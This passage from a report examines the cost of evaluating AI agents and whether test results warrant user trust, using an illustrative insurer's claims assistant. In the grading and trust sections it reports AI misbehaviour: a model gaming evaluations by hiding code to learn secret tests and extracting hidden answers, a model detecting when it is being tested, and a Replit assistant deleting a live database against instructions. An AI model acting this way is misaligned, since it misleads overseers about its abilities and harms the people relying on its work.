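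Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 complete attempts by other agents on three benchmarks and used them to train two small models, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After each step, the models make predictions from signs such as error messages, repeated actions and whether the agent has run any tests. If the confidence of either prediction is high enough, the harness ends the attempt and records the predicted result. The models are simple decision trees that run in under a millisecond, whereas asking a language model for a prediction at every step would use up much of the saving.

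With the required confidence set at 95% on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the attempts and was right about 95% of those. It saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens, and changed each agent's pass rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Lowering the required confidence to 75% saved 63% of the steps but raised the average change to 4.1 points. On the other two benchmarks, at the settings the researchers recommend, the method saved 18% to 25% of the steps and changed pass rates by about one to two points.

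The method relies on new agents succeeding and failing in recognisable ways, and it predicted failure much better than success. Outside SWE-bench Verified, its predictions of success were often wrong or too rare to be useful, so the researchers ranked agents using only its predictions of failure. Stopping an attempt and counting it as a failure can remove a success but never add one, so these errors can only lower an agent's pass rate. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, they lowered pass rates by an average of 2.0 points in one comparison, but by 4.6 points for one of the top three agents.

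EarlyEval would do little for the claims assistant, which usually replies after looking up a policy and a claim file. Shi and colleagues excluded attempts of fewer than 10 steps from their training data because attempts that short rarely contain enough evidence. The insurer also has to grade the explanation the customer receives, and an attempt that stops early doesn't produce one. The method is better suited to agents that work for dozens of steps towards a result a program can check.

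### Predicting an agent's score from cheap questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark without running the agent. It uses 100 short questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, which test skills such as reasoning, following instructions and writing short programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one task from the agent benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.19, while most of the short questions cost less than two cents each.

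The researchers had results from 14 models on both the short questions and four agent benchmarks. They selected short questions partly by how closely the results tracked the models' agent scores. They then fitted a weight to each question:

**predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀**

Each x is the model's result on one question, and each w is that question's weight. The test left out one model at a time, fitted the weights to the other 13 and predicted the missing score. The average error was 3.8 points, and the rank correlation was 0.81. A version that predicts which of two models is better was right for 84% of pairs. All of this cost less than 1% as much as the agent benchmarks.

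On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was only 0.67. This suggests the models' scores were so close that small errors changed their order.

With nearly 60,000 candidate questions and only 14 models, some questions will match the agent scores by chance. The selection for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks contain only text, includes 65 questions that test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models especially well. If so, the prediction relies partly on a model's general ability and could fail for a new model with an unusual mix of skills. Song and colleagues recommend updating the set of reference models as new types of model appear.

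A related system, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes disagreement between several predictors as one sign that a prediction may be unreliable.

For a product team, the main limitation of PACE is that all 14 models ran in the same harness, so the method predicts only how a change of model affects the score. If the insurer rewrites the assistant's instructions but keeps the model, the model's answers to the 100 short questions stay the same, and so does the prediction. PACE could help the insurer decide which new models to try in full, but only eight of the insurer's 100 yearly evaluations are trials of other models.

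### Is there a limit for agents?

In April 2026, Hugging Face wrote that agent benchmarks could shrink by a factor of 2 to 3.5 "at best", based on Ndzomga's filter. Newer results show that larger cuts are sometimes possible, but each involves a trade-off.

| Method | Saving | Score | Ranking | Diagnosis of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset spread over difficulty | 2.6-fold, with 200 of 519 questions | Within 1.4 points on average | Good | Same questions each time, but fewer of them |
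| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 2.6-fold, with 200 of 519 questions | Within 1.0 point on average | Very good | Hard to compare, because versions answer different questions |
| Mid-difficulty filter | 1.8- to 3.3-fold | Unreliable with a new scaffold | Good, except for close pairs | No very easy or very hard tasks |
| EarlyEval | 1.4- to 1.8-fold in input tokens | Within about 1 to 2 points on average | Good | Records end when the attempt stops |
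| PACE | More than 100-fold | Within 3.8 points on average | Rough | None |

A team can combine some of these methods. Running 200 of 519 questions and saving a third of the input tokens on each would cut input nearly fourfold, provided the two savings don't overlap. PACE is far cheaper than anything Hugging Face considered possible in April, but it only estimates which model is likely to do well in a standard harness. The old range of 2- to 3.5-fold is still a reasonable guide to how far a team can cut the number of questions when it needs to know whether its latest change did any harm.

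### A cheaper year for the claims assistant

The insurer can save more by also dropping most of its repeats. Suppose it replaces most of its full evaluations with quick checks that run 150 questions once each. At $0.60 to run and grade each attempt, a quick check costs $90. Once a month, it still runs all 400 questions five times. All figures are illustrative.

| Type of evaluation | Times a year | Attempts each time | Cost each time | Cost per year |
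|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 88 | 150 | $90 | $7,920 |
| Full evaluation | 12 | 2,000 | $1,200 | $14,400 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **$22,320** |

The yearly bill, excluding labels from claims specialists, falls 81%, from $120,000 to $22,320. To choose the 150 questions, the insurer can sort the questions within each type of request by past pass rate and pick from across the range. It should keep the same questions, grader and settings from one check to the next.

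The quick checks will catch a very large drop in the score but miss most moderate ones. The insurer can compare each check with the five saved attempts at the same questions from the latest full evaluation. By the earlier formulas for paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 to 2.7 points, so a drop must be about six to eight points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A quick check would detect a four-point drop only 30 to 45% of the time. The next full evaluation would probably reveal it, but by then customers may have been affected for up to a month.

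Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each of seven changes in a month lowers the assistant's score by one point, every quick check may look normal, especially if the developers compare each result only with the previous one. The full evaluation should reveal the seven-point loss, but the insurer then has to find out which changes caused it.

Damage to a small group of customers is even harder to detect. A proportional selection from the 400 questions would include about 38 complaints. If the pass rate on complaints fell by 15 points, the weighted score would drop by only 0.75 points, because complaints make up 5% of traffic. Scoring the complaints separately would detect a drop that large only about 80% of the time, or less often if their results vary more than average.

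With one attempt per question, developers also can't tell whether the assistant is consistent, and individual failures are hard to interpret. The assistant has a 50% pass rate on about 36 of the 150 questions, so about 18 would give a different result from one check to the next even if the assistant hadn't changed. Developers who investigated every new failure would waste much of their time on failures that were due to chance. A quick check can't rule out rare mistakes either, because 150 attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 2%.

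The insurer can recover some of this sensitivity by running a full evaluation whenever a quick check comes out at least two points below the saved score. That rule would flag a real four-point drop about 80% of the time. It would also flag about 20% of harmless changes, adding 16 to 20 full evaluations a year. The yearly bill would rise to about $41,000 to $47,000, still well under half of the original $120,000.

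## Does the cost of evaluation decide which systems are deployed?

Even the cheaper plan for the claims assistant costs $22,320 a year to run, and the insurer must also pay for the questions. A company that finds this too expensive may drop the project because it can't show that the assistant is good enough, release it with little testing, or build something whose results are easier to check. There are signs of all three in a few documented cases and in surveys of developers, but the surveys were mostly about other topics, and no study has isolated the cost of evaluation as the cause.

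### Projects that stall

LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, ran a public survey of 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About a third of respondents named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production, and 20% named slow responses. Fewer people mentioned cost than in earlier years, which LangChain attributes to falling model prices. The survey doesn't show whether teams hold an agent back because it works badly, in which case cheaper testing wouldn't help much, or because they can't prove that it works well.

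The most detailed study of agents in use also can't show whether the cost of evaluation decides which systems are deployed. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 developers, then concentrated on the 86 responses about systems in use or in a pilot. All 20 agents had reached users, so the interviews couldn't include a project abandoned for lack of a test. Gifts from 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the work.

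The best-documented case is a chatbot for people going through probate, the legal process of passing on a dead person's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was supposed to take three months and took more than 15. When asked where to find legal help, the chatbot suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but the state has none. The team wrote 91 test questions, then cut the list to 16 because running the test and having people review the replies took too long. The 16 included questions the chatbot had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that users would probably ask often.

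Running the model cost almost nothing. The developer estimated that 20 queries cost about 11 cents in one set-up, so asking all 91 questions would cost about 50 cents. The main expense was the reviewers' time. Even at four minutes per reply, which is what the insurer's specialists need, reviewing all 91 replies would take about six hours per round, and the team went through several rounds.

Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, gives a milder account, in which the team cut the list to 15 questions only after repeated testing and refinement. The chatbot launched in January 2026.

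A test of 16 questions is weak evidence that a chatbot is accurate. If the questions were a random sample and the chatbot passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 17%, compared with about 3% if it passed all of 91 questions. The court's administrative director had said the answers needed to be completely accurate.

The courts also gave up on matching the help that staff give by telephone, because the chatbot's answers were sometimes wrong or incomplete. The cost of human review shortened the test, but the chatbot's mistakes seem to have done more to delay the project and reduce its scope.

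### How much testing deployed systems get

Many agents reach users with little formal testing. In LangChain's survey, 52.4% of respondents said their organisations run tests on a fixed set of questions, and 37.3% evaluate the live product. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% do no evaluation. These figures may not hold for business in general, since 63% of respondents work in technology and about half are at companies with fewer than 100 people.

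Pan and colleagues found even less use of test sets. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had none and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which the team gives users different versions and compares the results. Of the other five, one built its set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

Cost is one likely reason some teams have no test set. Two teams in fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team customises its agent for each client, and because the tools and local ways of speaking differ, one test set can't serve them all. But the interviews don't show how many of the 15 teams would have built a test set if it had been cheaper.

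Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reports that two thirds of organisations release agents before they are ready to support them, based on a survey of 260 engineers and managers. This is weak evidence about evaluation, because an organisation may have tested a product that it isn't ready to support, and because Monte Carlo, which ran the survey, sells monitoring software.

Teams without a test set often have people check the agent's work instead. Of the 31 developers who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their deployed agents, 74% rely on people to check that outputs are correct, 52% use model judges and 42% use fixed rules, with many using more than one method. Some companies want to do without the human check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents with autonomous agents allow some changes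 based on automated test results alone or plan to within a year.

Having specialists check every reply before it goes out is affordable only at low volume. At the insurer's illustrative $5 per reply, $120,000 would cover 24,000 replies a year, or about 66 a day. Below that volume, checking every reply would cost less than the insurer's original testing plan and protect customers better. At 1,000 replies a day, it would cost over $1.8 million a year.

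### Choosing work that is easy to check

Companies may also avoid the cost of evaluation by choosing uses where success is easy to measure. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of developers with deployed agents wanted higher productivity, while 12% wanted to reduce risk. A team can measure productivity by timing a job with and without the agent. To show that an agent reduces risk, the team may have to wait a long time to see whether fewer accidents happen.

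Feedback is also much faster in some fields than in others. Programming agents can run their code against tests, but one interviewed team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from health insurers, learned of mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why so many agents aim to raise productivity, though companies would probably want productivity most even if every benefit were equally easy to measure.

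Other evidence suggests that the cost of evaluation does not strongly limit which uses teams choose. Customer service was the most common main use in LangChain's survey, at 26.5%, followed by research and data analysis at 24.4%. Both produce a lot of free text, which is expensive to grade well. If that expense strongly limited teams' choices, these uses should be less common.

The cost of checking may influence how companies design an agent more than which job they give it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 52% mainly serve the company's own employees, who can spot mistakes before customers see them. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives examples from large companies. Duke Energy uses agents to coordinate simulations for planning its power grid but leaves the decisions to its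 engineers. At DBS Bank, up to 80 agents in a row help draft a credit memo, and staff are still responsible for its conclusions.

Lorica also found that reaching production often depends on cleaning up data, documenting how work is done and improving internal software. Those jobs can be expensive too, so it is hard to attribute a stalled project to the cost of evaluation. Most of the results Lorica collected come from the companies themselves or their suppliers.

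### How much of development is evaluation?

In another page of their guide, *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), Husain and Shankar report that error analysis and evaluation took up 60 to 80% of development time on their projects. If the insurer's developers had spent 2,000 hours on the claims assistant, this work would have taken 1,200 to 1,600 of them. At $75 an hour, those hours would cost $90,000 to $120,000, about as much as the insurer's test set.

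Most of that time goes into reading outputs and working out why the system failed, with less spent on building automated checks. The page compares evaluation to debugging, and a team without a harness would still have to do much of this work to fix its product. So the figure doesn't mean that a harness takes 60 to 80% of a budget, or that a team would save that much without one. The figure also comes from consultants who teach evaluation, and their clients may have had more trouble with quality than most.

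Some practitioners think evaluation speeds up development. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls a disciplined process for evaluation and error analysis the biggest predictor of how fast a team progresses. This is a judgement from experience, and teams that test carefully may also be better organised in other ways, which could explain some of their speed.

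### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Alex Reibman, whose company AgentOps raised money to sell evaluation tools, now argues in *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* that most AI teams need good logs, quality assurance and taste instead of such products. In one of his examples, a consumer-goods company wanted to replace human survey respondents with simulated ones. It could test this by asking people and language models the same questions and comparing their answers using a standard statistical test, which needs little more than a spreadsheet.

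That is still an evaluation, and Reibman recommends that companies build their own. He objects to buying generic measures such as "relevancy" from a supplier that knows nothing about the product. His advice would save the insurer a software subscription but not the specialists' time. In another of his examples, a video-editing company needs experienced editors to judge its results, and the editors disagree with each other.

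In *Walking around the app* (2025), published in her newsletter Normcore Tech, Vicki Boykis makes a more modest case for starting with the live product. She considers daily checks of live outputs the minimum, and testing before release a luxury for teams with the engineers and tools to do it. She also wants developers to use the whole product constantly, because a broken button or a slow page can spoil it even when the model's answers are good.

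A large test set can also be a poor investment if models improve quickly. *The Return of the Eval*, a 2026 summary of the debate, describes teams that spent weeks labelling examples by hand before a better model eliminated the failures. It favours a short round of error analysis, in which someone spends half an hour reading 20 to 50 real outputs and writes a check for each kind of failure. The reading would cost $37.50 at the claims specialist's rate.

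Anthropic agrees that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, daily use and intuition. Its programming agent, Claude Code, started out that way, and the company later added tests for narrow matters such as concise answers, then for broader ones such as overcomplicated code. Another company, Bolt, began building its evaluation system when its agent was already widely used, and took three months to build it. In Anthropic's experience, informal testing stops working as a product grows, because users complain that the product has got worse and developers can't tell which change is responsible. Teams with a test set can also upgrade to a new model in days instead of weeks.

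Small products face a further problem with live comparisons, which need a lot of users to detect moderate changes. Suppose a new version of the claims assistant lowers the pass rate from 80% to 76%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop in an A/B test, the number of customers who have to receive each version is:

**2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.04² ≈ 1,700**

The insurer would also have to grade all 3,400 replies, and by the end about 70 customers would have received a wrong answer because of the new version. Detecting a fall to 60% would take only about 80 customers per version. Daily use and monitoring can therefore work well for a young product, where changes tend to have large effects, but a small company with a mature product may never have enough traffic to notice a four-point loss.

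The main objection to relying on monitoring is that it finds problems only after users have encountered them. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant that recommends the wrong shoes. But if the claims assistant wrongly tells an injured customer that the policy doesn't cover the accident, the customer may miss a deadline or go without treatment, and correcting the answer later won't undo that harm. The insurer needs to test for such failures before release, even if it finds most others through monitoring.

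### Regulated uses

In regulated fields, a company may need evidence from tests before it can launch a system. The evidence requirements for US banks' agents are currently unclear. Banks normally check the models they rely on through model risk management, but April 2026 guidance from the federal banking agencies (SR 26-2) excludes generative AI and agents. Hsu and colleagues argue that firms are adopting agents more slowly than the technology allows, partly because regulators and others who depend on a bank can't easily assess its agents. They don't measure this effect, and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, has an interest in the solution they propose.

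Their proposal would match the cost of the evidence to the risk. For a low-risk agent, a bank could use software to compile a profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent. The bank would test riskier agents in its own systems, and an independent assessor would test the riskiest. The profile would expire after a set period, and a change such as a new use, a new model or a missing safeguard could invalidate it sooner. A bank that changes its agents often would therefore pay for evidence repeatedly.

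Hsu and colleagues note that some banks lack the resources to evaluate the agents they want to use, and suggest that shared benchmarks could help. This directly links the cost of evaluation to who can deploy an agent, but they don't say how many banks are affected.

There seems to be no published figure for what a bank or insurer pays for such testing. The closest evidence is from Pan and colleagues, who heard about months spent collecting and labelling data. Three months of full-time work by one specialist at $75 an hour would cost about $36,000, not including test runs, independent assessment or legal advice.

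### When does testing pay for itself?

For the insurer, the answer depends mainly on how much damage a faulty release does. Suppose it releases a new version every month and one in five has a serious fault. Each faulty release costs $50,000 in staff time, compensation and lost customers, and testing catches 70% of the faulty versions in time. These figures are illustrative.

**yearly saving = releases × chance of a fault × loss × share caught**

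**12 × 0.20 × $50,000 × 0.70 = $84,000**

The original plan of 100 full evaluations costs $120,000 a year, which is $36,000 more than the $84,000 saving. The staged plan of 88 quick checks and 12 full evaluations costs $82,320 in its first year, including $60,000 for writing the questions, so the saving just covers it.

But the $60,000 leaves out discarded drafts and checking. With those included, the questions cost $100,000 in the first year and $20,000 in each later year. The table also shows the break-even loss, the loss per faulty release at which the saving equals the cost.

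| Plan | Yearly cost | Saving minus cost | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full evaluations, without the questions | $120,000 | −$36,000 | $71,400 |
| Staged plan, first year, with unchecked questions | $82,320 | +$1,680 | $49,000 |
| Staged plan, first year, with checked questions | $122,320 | −$38,320 | $72,800 |
| Staged plan, later years, with replacement questions | $42,320 | +$41,680 | $25,200 |

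If the insurer uses checked questions, it loses money in the first year and recovers it by the end of the second. If it also pays specialists $12,000 a year to label replies, it breaks even during the third. Maintaining the harness would delay the break-even point further.

The staged plan can catch as many faulty releases as the original one only if the insurer runs one of its 12 full evaluations just before each of the 12 releases. The other 88 full evaluations in the original plan help developers during the month, but they cost an extra $97,680. If each faulty release costs the insurer $50,000, catching every remaining fault would save only another $36,000. If each costs $200,000, the extra evaluations would recover their cost if they raised the share of faults caught from 70% to just over 90%.

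A company that can't afford 400 questions can still gain from a much smaller test. Fifty checked questions would cost the insurer $12,500, and five attempts at each before every release would add $1,800 a year. This test wouldn't reliably detect drops smaller than about six to ten points. If it caught 30% of faulty releases, it would save $36,000 for $14,300, a better first-year return than any plan in the table.

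The same arithmetic explains much of the disagreement over monitoring. If the insurer gives each new version to a tenth of its customers first and watches the results closely, it might cut the loss from a faulty release to $10,000. Testing would then save only $16,800 a year, less than the staged plan costs. But releasing to fewer customers won't reduce the loss much if most of it could come from one wrong answer, such as a denial of cover that leads to a lawsuit. If a faulty release could cost $1 million, even the original plan would be cheap compared with the losses it prevented. The 30% of faults that testing misses would still cost an average of $720,000 a year, so the insurer would also have to restrict what the assistant can do.

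The 70% catch rate is the least certain of these inputs. Anthropic's own tests missed losses of quality in three versions of Claude Code that it released within six weeks, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. In later years, the staged plan breaks even as long as it catches about 35% of faults. The insurer can estimate its own catch rate by running the test on old versions that turned out to be faulty and counting how many fail.

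## Do good test results give users reason to trust a system?

Suppose the insurer tells its customers that the claims assistant answers 80% of requests correctly. To conclude that they can rely on it, a customer with a burst pipe has to make five further assumptions. The test questions have to resemble the customer's own, and the grades have to be right. The assistant on the website has to be the version the insurer tested, and it has to behave there as it did in the test. The average also has to apply to this customer. If the customer is 90% sure of each assumption and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one of them is false, the assistant may still be good, but the 80% score is much weaker evidence that it is.

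### From test questions to a user's questions

A test stands in for real use, which nobody can fully observe in advance. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark must capture enough of the structure of real use to predict how a system will perform in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmarks often fail to do this and tend to overestimate how useful a system is in changing, real-world settings.

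A system can do well in tests and still fail dangerously in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to good results in use. One is a model from the health-software company Epic that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. A collection of such cases shows that this happens, but not how often.

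Even the same questions can produce different results when a person asks them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU by chatting however they liked with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants received a fixed payment plus ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also gave the questions directly to both models.

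When GPT-4o and Llama had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank, from 25 points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. People left out details from the full question, which lowered accuracy, but they also noticed some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of those. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

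The insurer avoids part of this problem because its questions come from customers' own messages. Good evidence supports that approach. When Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with newer models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 comparisons. That figure slightly overstates how good the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and almost any forecast would reflect that difference.

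A correct reply also doesn't guarantee that the customer succeeds. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure people instead of replies, and define a system's usefulness as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

**usefulness = ability after using the system − ability before**

The insurer could approximate this by counting how many customers send the right documents on the first attempt, with and without the assistant. That takes longer than grading replies, but it would reveal replies that are correct but that customers don't understand.

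### Wrong grades and changed versions

The insurer's own model judge gave a pass rate of 85% when the true rate was about 78%, so the customer has reason to ask who did the grading. Faulty answer keys can also distort both an agent's score and measures of how well it judges its own reliability. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose and most agents appeared better at judging their reliability. With those tasks included, an agent that was rightly confident looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

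The required answer format can affect which model ranks highest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, checked some of its results for three models against those of HELM, Stanford's collection of tests. On four benchmarks whose graders accepted only an exact match with a label, the average rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model the expected format, and the new study's prompts did not. The 0.25 is a rough figure because, with only three models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

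Grading is even harder when the system cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reports that its measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. A reader who sees just one score can't tell whether the evaluator counted cheating as success or failure, or left those attempts out.

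Even accurate test results are of little use to customers if they come from a different version of the system. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI in October and November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the public product's full safeguards refused throughout. All of this happened within about three weeks, so even a recent result can describe a variant that no customer will use.

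Behaviour can also change after release. Williams and colleagues often found that misbehaviour changed more while ChatGPT ran on a single model than it did from one model to the next. They can't fully separate the causes, which include OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions.

The insurer can make the assumption about versions fairly safe by asking its supplier for a fixed version of the model, recording the version with every result and keeping up its monthly checks. The customer can do none of this and has to rely on the insurer to say which version it tested, and when.

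### Behaviour outside the test

A model that detects a test may behave better during it than with customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor did, according to the highlights Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also warns, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

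Using real conversations also reduces this problem. In the replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues used, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Using real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as it does in real use.

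Ordinary differences between the test and the live product can matter as much as the model recognizing that it may be in a test. One forecast by Williams and colleagues, for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21, and these differences seem to account for most of the error. Tools that depend on outside information are especially hard to reproduce in a test.

Test results can also make a system look worse than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail a web-browsing test because of pop-ups or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The low score understates what the agent can do if the real product doesn't meet those obstacles, but it is a fair warning if the product does.

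For the claims assistant, the most direct check is to grade a sample of live replies and compare their pass rate with the test result. Grading 200 replies would cost $1,000 at the illustrative $5 each, and the live pass rate would have a standard error of 2.8 points. A single run of the test has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the difference between the two pass rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The comparison would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, but it would usually miss a gap of three or four points.

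### When the average hides the user's own case

The assistant's 80% is an average over all requests. A customer with a complaint should expect 60%, and one with a routine question 85%. Even these figures are averages, and the rate for questions about burst pipes under one policy could be much lower than 85%. The same customer might also get a different answer by asking again, which pass^k can detect but a single run can't.

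Mondal and Bhardwaj call this problem distributional concealment. In one of their cases, which is especially relevant to insurance, a health-care algorithm predicted what patients would cost the insurer instead of how much care they needed, so too few Black patients were enrolled. High average accuracy in predicting costs could not have revealed the problem. Someone had to compare results across groups of patients, using a better measure of need.

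In principle, a system could flag which of its replies users should doubt. Rabanser and colleagues found that the stated confidence of the agents they tested has come closer to the agents' actual success rate, but that has limited value to a user. If an assistant was right 80% of the time and said "I'm 80% sure" after every reply, its stated confidence would match its success rate perfectly, but the user still wouldn't know which replies to check.

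The customer needs the assistant's confidence to be higher on correct replies than on wrong ones. Models have generally improved at this on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA's more open-ended ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The insurer would have to measure this on its own assistant before telling customers to pay attention to the assistant's confidence.

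### Systems that passed and then failed customers

AI systems can pass a company's tests and still fail in use. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members, who had chosen to take part. Plumb reports that among those whose organisations test before release, 61% had in the previous 12 months seen at least one agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

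That sounds like a verdict against testing, but even a useful test would produce a figure of this size. Take the illustrative numbers from the insurer's cost calculation: 12 releases a year, a serious fault in one out of five, and a test that catches 70% of the faults. About 6% of releases are then faulty and get through, and the chance that this happens at least once in a year is:

**1 − (1 − 0.06)^12 ≈ 52%**

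A company that releases more often would almost certainly report such a failure. To judge the tests, the survey would have needed a question about how many faulty versions the tests stopped.

Respondents seemed less willing to rely on tests alone. Among those with autonomous agents, the share who allowed, or planned to allow, some changes to live systems without review fell from 75% in July to 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

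The two surveys reached different people, and a real change of 19 points within a month would be surprising. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say over buying AI, compared with 44% in July. The share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, so the difference in job roles doesn't explain the whole drop. But people chose whether to respond, so the July and August respondents may also differ in ways the surveys didn't record.

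Even so, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. When asked which single investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, 26% chose monitoring of live systems and 21% chose automated evaluation. These answers are consistent with companies wanting test results before they release a change, but not wanting to rely on those results alone.

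Test results matter more when people check less of the system's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, yet unacceptable when it works on its own. They mention an incident in which an AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Requiring a person to approve the deletion could have prevented it.

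### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. It is warranted if the system is right often enough for that person's purpose, which depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily the person could check. If p is the chance that a reply is correct, L the loss from acting on a wrong one and c the cost of checking, it makes sense to rely on the reply without checking when:

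**(1 − p) × L < c**

Equivalently, p must be greater than 1 − c/L. Suppose a customer can check a reply by phoning the insurer, which takes time worth $10 and always gives the right answer. The losses in the table are illustrative.

| Type of request | Pass rate | Loss from a wrong reply | Pass rate needed to skip the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 85% | $40 | 75% |
| Account-specific | 70% | $100 | 90% |
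| Complaint | 60% | $500 | 98% |

The assistant therefore deserves trust for routine questions but not for the other two kinds. The 80% average would mislead a customer with a complaint, and it wouldn't help a customer with a routine question who doesn't know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

How much people actually trust a system depends on more than its test results. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model, and told different groups different figures for its accuracy. People followed the model more when the stated figure was higher, but the effect shrank once they had seen how often the model was right.

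Errors that people see can outweigh a good record. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Both experiments used simple forecasts and predate today's chatbots, so they are only a guide to how customers might treat the claims assistant.

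Customers can reasonably give some weight to their own experience, because their own questions are the ones that matter to them and may be harder than the test. But a handful of replies is a very small sample. If the assistant has an 80% chance of being right each time, about 26% of customers who ask five questions will get at least two wrong answers, and 33% will get none wrong. The first group is likely to trust the assistant too little and the second too much, although it is equally accurate for both.

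Surveys suggest that people want evidence of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including wrong answers and the work of checking them. In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring.

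People don't always act on what they say would persuade them. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, yet about two thirds of employees who used it said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. An insurer can't assume from cautious survey answers that customers will check its assistant's replies.

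### What a test report needs to state

A user can judge whether trust is warranted only with more than a score. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank should describe an agent's reliability as a limited claim that a test can disprove. Their profile has five parts:

**profile = {scope, evidence, minimum results, validity, issuer}**

The scope states how independently the agent works, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. Each of these statements can be checked and found false. For example, the bank's claim that people approve the agent's actions fails if the approval logs show that they accept everything automatically.

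The profile also applies to one deployment, rather than to a product or model in general. At minimum, the bank records the model and its version, the software around it, available tools, access rights, operating environment, the person responsible and the date when this set-up was in force. An agent that can only read test data carries different risks from the same product with access to real accounts.

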